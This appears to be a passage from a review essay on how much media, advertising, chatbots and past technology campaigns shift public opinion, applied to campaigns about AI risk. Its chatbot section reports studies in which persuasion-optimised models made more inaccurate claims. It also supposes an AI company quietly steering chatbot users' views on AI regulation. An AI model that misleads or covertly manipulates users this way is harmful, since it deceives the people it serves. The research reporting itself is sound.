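*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on Facebook, with 23,377 participants. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, the researchers showed some participants fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of what these participants saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures, including how extreme people's views were, how they rated the candidates and whether they believed false claims.

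Experiments on YouTube-style recommendations also found little effect on opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next. Some participants saw recommendations in which three of every four videos took the same side as the last one they had watched, while others saw two of every four. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their opinions. The fourth experiment, which used videos that became steadily more extreme, also found little effect.

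The most convincing explanation for the different results is that the researchers changed different things. Chmel and colleagues introduced people to new creators, and switching on X's algorithm showed them new accounts, while Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to sources people already knew. Someone who has heard a friend's opinions for ten years won't forget them after three months of seeing fewer of the friend's posts on Facebook. The X experiment supports this explanation, since switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off did not.

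Much of what changed on Facebook also had little to do with politics. Political posts made up about 7% of the typical user's feed, and about 55% of those came from like-minded sources. Cutting these like-minded political posts by a third would remove roughly one post in 80 from the feed. The other posts removed were nonpolitical, such as holiday photographs. Posts from sources without a clear political leaning replaced much of the removed content, so people saw only slightly more of the other side's arguments.

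On the YouTube lookalike, the groups saw slightly different recommendations for only 15 to 30 minutes. Someone choosing at random from the slanted recommendations would pick only about one more video per session that took the same side as the one before. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did affect the opinions of political moderates, so videos could persuade people on this site even though a slightly different mix of recommendations didn't. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't rule out effects of long-term exposure.

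The questions differed as well. Many of the Facebook measures concerned political loyalties and views of candidates, which rarely change during a presidential campaign. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found effects on views of the war in Ukraine and the Trump investigations, both fairly recent subjects in 2023. They found none on party identity, so the X and Facebook results don't conflict on that point.

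The studies also conflict less than they seem to on other questions. Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment, with 23,377 participants, could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. The effects of X's algorithm and of the creators were mostly about that size or smaller, so the experiment could have missed a similar effect on Facebook.

The positive results may be partly luck, since the effect of switching on X's algorithm comes from 1,206 people and the creator results come from groups of a few hundred. A month-long TikTok experiment with college students, which Chmel and colleagues cite, found no change in attitudes. The X result is the more reliable of the two positive results, since chance alone would produce a combined effect that large only about four times in a thousand.

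### From the viewers to the whole country

All these estimates describe the people in the experiments, while most of the public never sees a given campaign. Suppose half the public supports strict regulation of AI, 5% of the public watches a campaign's videos, and support among those viewers rises by 4 points to 54%. If nobody else changes their mind, national support becomes:

(5% × 54) + (95% × 50) = 50.2

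The campaign has raised national support by 0.2 points. In the US, that is about half a million adults, which might be a good return on a modest budget. But ordinary polls are too small to detect it. A pollster would need to interview nearly a million people before the campaign and as many again afterwards to have a good chance of distinguishing the change from noise.

To move national support by a full point, the campaign would need to have the same effect on a quarter of the public, or five times the effect on its original viewers. Even the 4-point effect may be optimistic. It corresponds to about 0.1 SD, roughly the effect Chmel and colleagues got by paying people to watch some 60 videos. A person who comes across one sponsored video would presumably change less.

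A campaign could shift average opinion more within a narrower target group. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so if all the viewers were under 30, a quarter of that age group would have watched, and support among them would rise by 1 point. Viewers may also talk to friends, and journalists may write about a popular video, so some people who never watched could change their minds. The experiments would miss these effects because they compared individuals who mostly had no contact with each other.

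The audience of a real campaign may also be less persuadable than the participants in an experiment. A channel about AI risk probably attracts many people who already worry about AI, and they have less room to change. Creators who post mostly apolitical content can partly avoid this problem because people follow them for other reasons.

### Whether the results carry over to AI risk

Opinions about extinction from AI are less settled than opinions about Trump, which should make them easier to change. For example, two people might both put the risk at 5% before a creator they trust argues that it is 25%. The one who has read about the risk for years might move 10% of the way to the creator's estimate, to 7%, while the one who has barely thought about it might move 40% of the way, to 13%.

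The same weight works against the campaign when the two people hear an opposing argument. If another trusted creator then says the risk is only 1%, the first person's estimate falls to about 6% and the second's to about 8%. The second person's estimate has still moved further overall but has lost more than half of its gain. When an issue is unsettled, whoever can keep repeating their message therefore has an advantage, and AI companies have creators and advertising budgets too.

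The field experiments give mixed support to the idea that people with unsettled views change more. The effects of left-leaning creators looked larger among lighter users of social media, who had presumably heard less from creators before, and smaller among Democrats, who already agreed with much of the message. But X's algorithm seemed to influence mainly Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive to conservative posts. Both studies were too small to compare these groups reliably. They also divided people by party or habits, not by how much they had thought about a subject.

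Climate change is the topic in the creator experiment closest to a long-term technological risk. Neither kind of left-leaning creator detectably changed people's attitudes to climate policy or their donations to climate causes. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the donations didn't change because the creators discussed climate least. But by their own count, the mostly apolitical creators discussed democracy about as little, and donations to democracy causes rose. People may have had firmer opinions on climate, in which case campaigns about AI might do better. Or it may be harder to persuade people about distant dangers than about election rules and living costs.

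Another reason for caution is that people may see a different number of videos in an AI campaign. About 4% of the mostly apolitical creators' videos concerned climate policy, so a typical viewer would have seen two or three of these in four and a half months. Many people who come across a sponsored video about AI may see even fewer on the subject, although regular followers of an AI-risk channel would see many more.

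Party politics probably helped the left-leaning creators in a way that an AI campaign can't copy. Their viewers heard similar arguments from Democratic candidates, journalists and friends all autumn, and each video could build on those arguments. A person persuaded by a video about AI takeover may hear nothing more about it for weeks. But a viewer who doesn't connect AI with either party has less reason to reject the message out of party loyalty.

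Regular viewing of trusted creators could probably change what people believe about AI risk by around 0.1 SD, and perhaps by more among people new to the subject. There is much less reason to expect viewers to act on those beliefs. The creators in 2024 had no detectable effect on participation, even though they had a simple request, to register and vote, and an election with a fixed date, both of which videos about superintelligence usually lack.

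## Advertising campaigns and chatbots as persuaders

Creators depend on people choosing to watch them. Campaigns can also buy adverts, which reach people who haven't chosen to watch but rarely hold their attention for long. Political scientists have tested adverts far more often than creators, mostly during elections, and have usually found very small effects.

### Election adverts

*The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports experiments from 29 separate weeks of the 2016 presidential race, with 34,000 people in total. The experiments tested 49 professional adverts, most of them attacks on Donald Trump. Participants watched one or two of these, or a car insurance advert if they were in the control group, then answered questions about the candidates.

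On average, an advert moved the rating of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions could be due to chance. Inattention can't explain such small effects, because over 90% of the people who saw a campaign advert remembered seeing one.

A common reply is that a tiny average effect can hide a large effect on the right people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues this and criticizes research on digital platforms for neglecting targeted campaigns. But Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences and found that the adverts worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground and other states. A few of their 59 results also looked large, as one would expect by chance. If journals had published only those, scholars might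 have built theories to explain them. This is a good reason to be wary of a striking result from any single advert experiment.

Another reply is that one advert is too small a dose. A pollster compared such experiments to feeding people a single potato chip and then testing their health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online adverts against Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It aimed them at persuadable voters who paid little attention to politics, and withheld them from a random control group. The platforms identified about 60% of the people Acronym wanted to reach, and showed them an average of 754 adverts each.

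Turnout in the treatment group was 0.06 percentage points lower than in the control group, with a margin of error from −0.3 to +0.2. It rose by 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Acronym would have wanted this pattern, but it was only just statistically significant, and the researchers added the comparison to their plan after seeing early voting data. Voter records don't include which candidate people voted for, so the experiment can't show whether anyone switched.

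People also took in much less than 754 adverts' worth of material. They clicked on 1% of the promoted news stories, and nearly half the videos did not play for even two seconds with at least half the picture on screen. Because the averages include the 40% of people whom the platforms never identified, the effects on those who actually got the adverts may have been up to two-thirds larger, but they would still be tiny.

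### Why ballot measures are different

Opinions about presidential candidates are unusually hard to change. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, visits, television and online adverts. The table shows the average effects in the earlier experiments.

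| Type of election and timing | Effect on support (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | +0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | +2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | +4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | +3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

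The figure for the last two months of a general election means persuading about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman think that by then voters have heard the arguments from both sides, and that most follow their party anyway. Ballot measures have no party label, which leaves more room for persuasion.

AI currently resembles a ballot measure in that voters don't clearly favor either party on it, so the results for presidential candidates may understate what adverts about AI could do. But over half of the estimates for ballot measures come from one study of mail, and a voter who gets a leaflet about a ballot measure will soon vote on that exact question, unlike someone who sees an advert about superintelligence. Studies of early contact with voters in general elections are perhaps a better guide to whether the effects of adverts about AI would last. The initial effect of that contact seems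 to have disappeared, though few studies checked.

### A month of climate adverts for Republicans

The closest precedent for an advertising campaign about AI risk is a campaign about climate change. In the summer of 2019, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues ran online video adverts for a month in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and they published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, the videos featured people whom Republicans might trust, including an evangelical Christian scientist, a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. The general described rising seas as a threat to military bases.

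The researchers randomly chose which ZIP codes got the adverts. An advertising software company then used statistical models to find conservatives with middling views on climate change and, Grist reports, showed them the adverts as often as possible. People in the treatment group received about seven videos on average, through Facebook, YouTube and banner adverts, and did not have to watch them. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them in ZIP codes with adverts.

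After the campaign, Republicans in the treatment group were more likely than those in the control group to say that global warming was real (40% vs. 33%), that humans were causing it (29% vs. 19%), and that it would harm future generations (41% vs. 25%).

The first of these beliefs is the most relevant to AI, because it concerns serious harm that mostly lies in the future. A rise from 25% to 41% is about 0.45 standard deviations (SD). Chmel and colleagues, who paid people to watch about 60 videos by creators, found effects of around 0.1 SD. It is hard to believe that seven adverts in a crowded feed had over four times that effect, especially since some of the people who received them must have scrolled past. If half scrolled past, support among the other half would have had to rise by 32 points.

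Chance could explain much of the difference. The second survey included 540 Republicans. If half were in each group, the margin of error on each comparison would be about 8 points, so the 7-point difference could be zero and the 16-point difference could be 8. The true margins are probably wider, because the researchers randomized ZIP codes rather than individuals. Neighbors tend to have similar opinions, so a few unusual places can shift a group's average.

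Other field experiments also make a very large effect less likely. *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) randomized ZIP codes in Florida during the 2018 elections. Facebook and Instagram users there saw a Democratic-leaning group's adverts more than 1.1 million times and watched them to the end over 100,000 times, but the effects were very small. Those adverts were meant to win votes, which may be harder than changing a belief about the climate. However, targeted adverts about immigration and LGBTQ policy moved people's positions by only about 0.01 SD in a large field experiment cited in a study of Russian propaganda by Eady and colleagues.

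Goldberg and colleagues had reason to expect a better result, because a conservative who has heard about climate change only from Democrats may listen to a general. But the experiment compared adverts featuring these messengers with no adverts, so it can't show how much the messenger mattered. Democrats in the treatment group were also more likely than those in the control group to say that warming was real (93% against 87%) and that humans were causing it (85% against 76%), although the researchers had designed the videos for Republicans. Perhaps the facts persuaded people regardless of who presented them, or perhaps the ZIP codes with adverts already had more people who worried about the climate.

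The adverts probably changed some minds, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The researchers didn't measure how long the effect lasted, and they acknowledge that changing people's beliefs doesn't always lead them to support a policy. AI campaigners could use almost the same design and add a second survey some months later to measure how much of the effect remained.

### What 32 million exposures can mean

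Campaigners often measure success by how many people they reach. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, an organization with close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. At least 32 million US users may have seen its posts in the eight months before that year's presidential election, according to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023).

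The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines. People who got more of the Russian posts didn't detectably change their positions on eight policy issues, or their choice of candidate, compared with people who got fewer or none.

Part of the explanation is that most users were exposed to hardly any Russian posts. The top 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the top 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average was about four Russian posts a day. If 1,000 users had that average and the same concentration, ten of them would get 280 posts a day each, the next 90 would get about 12 each, and the other 900 would each get roughly one every 11 days.

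The heavily exposed users were also poor targets. Strong Republicans got about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, and most of them presumably already planned to vote for Trump. And the Russian posts competed with 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians in the average user's timeline.

The study is weaker evidence that propaganda fails than it might seem. Nobody randomized who got the posts, and the top 1% of the sample is only about 15 people. For nearly all the policy issues, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 SD. But the best field experiments on creators and feeds found effects of about 0.1 SD, which this study could easily have missed. It does show that the total number of views is a poor measure of persuasion, because a million views of videos about AI could come from a million people who watched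 once or from 10,000 enthusiasts who watched a hundred times each.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In surveys, conversations with chatbots change opinions more than adverts do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two directly. A video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition raised viewers' support by 13.5 percentage points. Discussing the question with one of four chatbots raised other participants' support by an average of 20.3 points.

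The video may have had more effect per minute than the chatbot, despite its smaller total effect. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote about 600 words and the participant typed about 70, which must take several minutes. The video's 13.5 points are far more than adverts have achieved in most field experiments, which suggests that guaranteed attention inflates the results for both the video and the chatbot.

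*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in 2025, is the largest study of why chatbots persuade. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The researchers gave the chatbots different instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Chatbots told to provide lots of facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports bigger gains from differences in how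 developers trained a model after its initial training.

The same changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

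The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones. An honest campaign could therefore drop some false claims without becoming much less persuasive, but it would have to check for them, because its audience probably won't. In later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

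Those experiments also compared AI with skilled humans. Champion debaters who had prepared for hours moved opinions by 8.3 points on the 100-point scale, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers made the AI write about 50 words at a time and wait about 90 seconds before each reply, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practiced against it. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So the AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it said more in the time available.

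Chen and colleagues, however, found that the same fact-heavy instructions made no difference to persuasiveness on average. The instructions made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, with an effect of 12.7 points instead of 17.1.

Chatbots can also persuade people to donate small amounts of money. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. Unlike in Chmel and colleagues' experiment, participants were donating their own money, but £1 is a weak test of their willingness to give. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

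Opinions lasted somewhat better. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. In the earlier study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

### Chatbots that talk about AI

There seems to be no published randomized experiment in which a chatbot argues that AI could cause human extinction. *DeliberationBench* (2026) covers a related subject, since six of its twelve topics concern how AI chatbots interact with people, but its participants discussed policy proposals with a chatbot that was not trying to persuade them. It tested whether their views changed in the same direction as in deliberative polls, in which ordinary people discuss an issue at length.

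As in other chatbot experiments, the study's control group had a neutral conversation with the chatbot, in this case about travel. This control matters even more when the subject is AI, because anyone who talks to a chatbot learns something about AI. They might become more worried if its fluency impresses them, or less worried if they catch it in a mistake.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents talked with people about AI policy to gather their opinions, under instructions not to manipulate or deceive them. The study therefore didn't test persuasion.

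The best available evidence on whether a chatbot can persuade people about a technology comes from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues. They paid about 2,900 people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which either presented it favorably or gave a balanced account of its pros and cons. The favorable version made attitudes 0.17 SD more positive, and a difference of 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. A conversation can evidently change opinions about a technology, but most people know social media from daily use and are much less familiar with the idea of extinction from AI. That unfamiliarity might make them easier to persuade or less willing to take the argument seriously.

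A campaign that openly offered people a chatbot would presumably have to tell them what it was for. Hackenburg and colleagues report that other research has found that labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. A warning may have more effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a short, general warning gave participants some protection against a chatbot that then tried to change their views.

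### When people can scroll past

All these conversations took place because researchers paid for them. Outside a survey, a campaign has to persuade people to start one, and those who decline lower the average effect, just as people who never see a video do. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 2% of those invited accept, and that support for AI regulation rises by 20 points among them. Average support among everyone invited then rises by only 0.4 points. An advert seen by the same number of people would do better if it raised their support by half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

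The 2% would also differ from paid participants. Many may already be worried, like the audience of a channel about AI risk, and others may come to argue. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average, which is encouraging for campaigners. However, they had already sat down to do a survey and had no feed of other things to look at.

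The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how rarely a political subject comes up when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers chose basic income partly because it would fit into conversations about jobs, money and AI, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had still mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the home screen, which raised the share to 60%. Over the eight weeks, fewer than one conversation in 20 included the subject.

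An AI company with a popular chatbot could try to influence opinion on AI regulation at very little cost, because it doesn't have to pay people to use the chatbot. The experiment suggests that doing this discreetly would have little effect on each person. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue openly to have much effect, which would make users more likely to object and make it easier for governments to intervene.

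## Campaigns about earlier technologies

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and survivors die slowly of radiation sickness. Campaigners had spent months preparing for the broadcast. They wanted a "nuclear freeze", an agreement by the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, describes how they got hold of advance copies, organized viewing parties and sent local groups discussion guides. One activist boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

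Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023), an article named after the film, credits it with helping to shift US strategy in the Cold War. According to *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018), by Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), the film played a major role in shaping American opinion about nuclear weapons. PSR is not neutral, since its members discussed the film on more than 150 television programs around the time of its broadcast.

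### What *The Day After* changed

The surveys from the time found much less effect. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports telephone interviews with a national sample on the evening of the broadcast, 510 before the film and 418 after it. There was no change in support for a mutual freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, or beliefs about how likely and how terrible a nuclear war would be.

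The two sets of interviews were only a few hours apart, so other news had almost no time to affect the answers. But the samples were small. About 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze in the early 1980s, and at that level of support the comparison has a margin of error of about 5 points. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations, typical of the better experiments on creators and feeds, would have added only 3 points. Adams could easily have missed a shift of that size, which would represent 3 million of the film's viewers.

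One answer did change, in a direction hardly anybody expected. Adams asked whether nuclear war was more likely under President Reagan or under Walter Mondale, a Democrat running to replace him. The share who refused to pick either rose from 47% to 58%, so fewer people linked Reagan in particular with nuclear war. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Reagan's secretary of state may have contributed to the shift by arguing on ABC straight after the film that the administration's policies were preventing such a war.

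Dozens of other researchers studied the film. Fiske (1986) reviewed their work in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and concluded that the film mainly made people think about nuclear war more. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) thought the polls had missed a lot. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards.

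| Measure | Fiske's review | Schofield and Pavelchak |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of nuclear war | Rose, then faded after several weeks | Rose |
| Expected chance of surviving a war | Fell | Fell |
| Estimated probability of a war | Essentially no change | Changed |
| Belief that one's own political action can help | Essentially no change | Fell |
| Policy preferences | No measurable change | – |
| Intention to act | Rose in limited ways | Rose, especially among viewers |

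Asking the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect, which may be why Schofield and Pavelchak found effects that others missed. But events in the weeks between surveys could also change people's answers, and that autumn was unusually tense. Overpeck lists the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner in September, a NATO exercise in early November that the Soviet military nearly mistook for an attack, and a deadlock in arms talks. However, Americans' sense of imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film aired, according to survey data in a master's thesis by Powell.

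People who hadn't watched the film also thought more about nuclear war afterwards and became more hopeless about it. Fiske attributes this to the publicity, which included a *Newsweek* cover. That is probably right, but the whole country was exposed to both the publicity and the news from Europe, so the surveys can't fully separate their effects.

### Why so many viewers kept their opinions

Fiske gives several reasons why policy preferences didn't change. Most people already supported a mutual freeze, so few were left to persuade. The film also didn't argue for a policy or suggest that ordinary people could do anything. ABC had even cut a reference to the deployment of American missiles in Europe.

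Viewers could also fit the film into their existing beliefs. Overpeck describes two families interviewed by a news program. The one that supported a freeze saw the film as a slap in the face for the complacent, while the one that opposed it saw propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series about life under Soviet occupation, came from the other side of politics and had no more success. Adams questioned people before and after it aired. EPPC (1987), published by the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, reports that among those who watched, the share who thought the US spent too much on its military went from 45% to 42%, while the share who thought it spent too little stayed at 15%.

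Few viewers of *The Day After* took any action. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. A candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the film takes place, drew just over 500 people. Other viewers called antinuclear groups, but Fiske found that they mostly wanted information. Overpeck nevertheless thinks the film got many people to join the debate, but campaigners for a nuclear freeze were already organizing on a large scale, and hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York the year before it aired.

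The claim that the film changed strategy rests largely on its effect on President Reagan. He wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed", and Overpeck reports that it helped convince him that nobody could win a nuclear war. But his first response was to speed up research on missile defense, and he went ahead with the new missiles in Europe, which the freeze campaign did not want. A film might influence a president without changing public opinion, but then the size of its audience matters much less than whether the president watches it.

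### Genetically modified food and the amplification of risk

British newspapers and broadcasters ran alarming coverage of genetically modified (GM) food for several months in the spring of 1999. Much of it followed a dispute over a scientist's claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The episode became a test of the theory of social amplification of risk, which Roger Kasperson and other American researchers had proposed in 1988.

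In this theory, the process starts with an event or a claim, such as the result with the rats. Scientists, journalists, campaign groups, officials and friends pass it on, and each of them can make the danger seem larger or smaller. An editor may keep the story on the front page for a week, or a regulator may call the event routine. People react to the version that reaches them, and their reactions have further effects. If shoppers stop buying a product, supermarkets withdraw it, and people take the withdrawal as another sign of danger. The process can also work in reverse, leading people to pay little attention to a serious but familiar hazard such as radon gas in their homes.

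Researchers seldom have survey data from before a scare, because nobody knows when one will start. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) is an exception, with data on British attitudes before, during and after an increase in coverage of GM food. People saw GM food as riskier when coverage was heavy and as less risky again when it declined. They also came to see fewer benefits in it, and that change lasted after coverage declined. The coverage did not affect trust in the regulators responsible for protecting the public.

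The fall in perceived benefits may have mattered more than the temporary alarm. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argue in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that people's views of GM food depended on whether they saw any benefit in it, as well as on how dangerous they thought it was. A shopper who sees no benefit in a modified tomato has no reason to accept even a tiny risk. A poll about danger alone would have suggested that opinion had recovered by the end of the scare.

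Frewer and colleagues had no comparison group that missed the coverage, and British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products during the same period. Supporters of the amplification theory would count the removals as part of amplification, but the removals are also a competing explanation for any effect attributed to the news stories alone.

The public may also have been uneasy before the newspapers took up the subject. ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999) notes that researchers had warned of a controversy as early as 1995, four years before it peaked. The theory's critics similarly point out that journalists respond to what their audiences already care about, so heavy coverage can be a result of public concern as well as a cause. HSE (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concluded that the theory raised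 useful questions but didn't give a coherent account of how the media affect people.

### Balanced information about nanotechnology

In the 2000s, few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. Those who said they knew about it were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators therefore expected support to grow as more people learned about it, an idea researchers call the familiarity hypothesis.

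Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and his colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,850 people. Some read balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits, and the rest got none. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reports no support for the familiarity hypothesis. Instead, the information divided people, with those who valued equality and community focusing on the risks and those with more individualistic values being more favorable. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the experiment, liking technology had led people in the earlier polls to look for information about nanotechnology, rather than the other way round.

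Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failures*, calls this influence of group values on beliefs about danger "cultural cognition". He attributes it to people's discomfort with believing that something they admire is harmful or something they despise does good. For example, someone who admires entrepreneurs would rather not hear that their products are dangerous, while someone who thinks big companies have too much power will find the same warning easy to accept.

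Who delivers the message also matters. In *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues ran a second experiment on how the apparent values of the people arguing about nanotechnology affected the division in opinion. If listeners give more credit to advocates who seem to share their values, a campaign can widen that division by choosing only spokespeople who appeal to one side.

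An average can hide this sort of effect. If a video makes half its viewers 10 points more worried and the other half 10 points less worried, the average doesn't change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the video did nothing.

Rude comments from other readers can also divide an audience. In *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Anderson, Brossard, Scheufele and their colleagues had people read a neutral blog post about nanotechnology, followed by polite or rude comments. The rude comments widened differences in how worried readers were, depending on how religious they were and whether they already supported the technology, but didn't increase worry overall. Even a campaign that scripts its YouTube videos carefully has little control over rude comments below them.

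Both results come from reactions to a single text, so they don't show how long the division would last. John Gastil, one of Kahan's colleagues, predicted in a statement from the Nanotechnology Project that if nanotechnology got more attention, attitudes might split as they had over nuclear power and climate change. Nanotechnology never became a major public issue, so his prediction hasn't really been tested.

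### How climate change became a party issue

Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) made a stronger case for action than *The Day After* had. Jessica Nolan surveyed cinema audiences before and after they watched it, and reported in 2010 that it increased their knowledge, concern and willingness to cut their own emissions. But people who buy a ticket to a film about global warming are not typical, and her second study found that willingness didn't necessarily lead to action.

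Grant Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore effect*, compared purchases of carbon offsets (voluntary payments that fund emission cuts elsewhere) in places within ten miles of a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* with purchases in places farther away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in the nearby places relative to the others. The two sets of places had followed similar patterns at other times, which makes it more likely that the film caused the increase. But Jacobsen found little evidence that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later. Very few people bought offsets at all, so even a 50% rise involved a small part of the public.

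Climate change was already becoming a partisan subject in 1997, although many people have blamed Gore, a former Democratic vice president who ran for president in 2000, for making it one. That autumn, President Clinton's administration campaigned for an international climate treaty, and opponents responded with their own adverts. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate and found that overall opinion hardly changed. The gap between the parties' strong supporters grew, however, because strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans did not.

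Few voters have time to study atmospheric physics, so they take cues from politicians they trust. An issue usually becomes attached to a party when that party's leaders adopt it, which gives the other party's leaders a reason to attack it. Journalists then report the argument as a contest between the two. After some years, a person's view of the issue also shows which party they support. A Republican who becomes worried about the climate may then have to disagree with his friends, though his opinion alone will not affect the temperature. This is why the climate campaigners who targeted Republicans in 2019 used a retired general and an evangelical scientist.

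Gore's film may have strengthened the connection even as it persuaded some viewers. Nobody ran an experiment that could measure both effects, because most Republicans who knew about the film had never watched it.

### The chemtrails conspiracy theory

Solar geoengineering is the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Online discussion of it developed without any famous film or spokesman. Most people know little about the idea, and much of what they find online concerns "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft are secretly spraying the population with chemicals.

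Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner (2017) estimated in *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media* that conspiracy claims made up about 60% of social media discussion of geoengineering over a decade. In a 2016 survey of 1,000 Americans, about 10% called the chemtrails theory completely true and another 20% to 30% called it somewhat true. Belief was about equally common in both parties.

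A single survey can't show that the posts persuaded them. Some believers presumably distrusted the government first and found the theory later, and some people who answered "somewhat true" may never have heard of chemtrails before the survey. But the case suggests that when few people know about a technology, a small and active group can supply most of what a curious person finds. Serious researchers published on geoengineering throughout that decade, yet they accounted for only a minority of the online conversation.

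### How closely AI resembles these cases

Of the earlier technologies, nuclear weapons are the nearest match to AI in the gap between the danger people saw and how little they did about it. In a Pittsburgh survey that Fiske and her colleagues ran in the early 1980s, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and most Americans didn't expect to survive one. Yet they seldom thought about it, and most did nothing. Jain's poll found a similar gap among voters who expected extinction from AI. Antinuclear activists differed from everyone else mainly in thinking about the subject often and in believing that they could help prevent a war. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right that *The Day After* weakened viewers' belief that they could help prevent a war, a frightening film about AI could have a similar effect.

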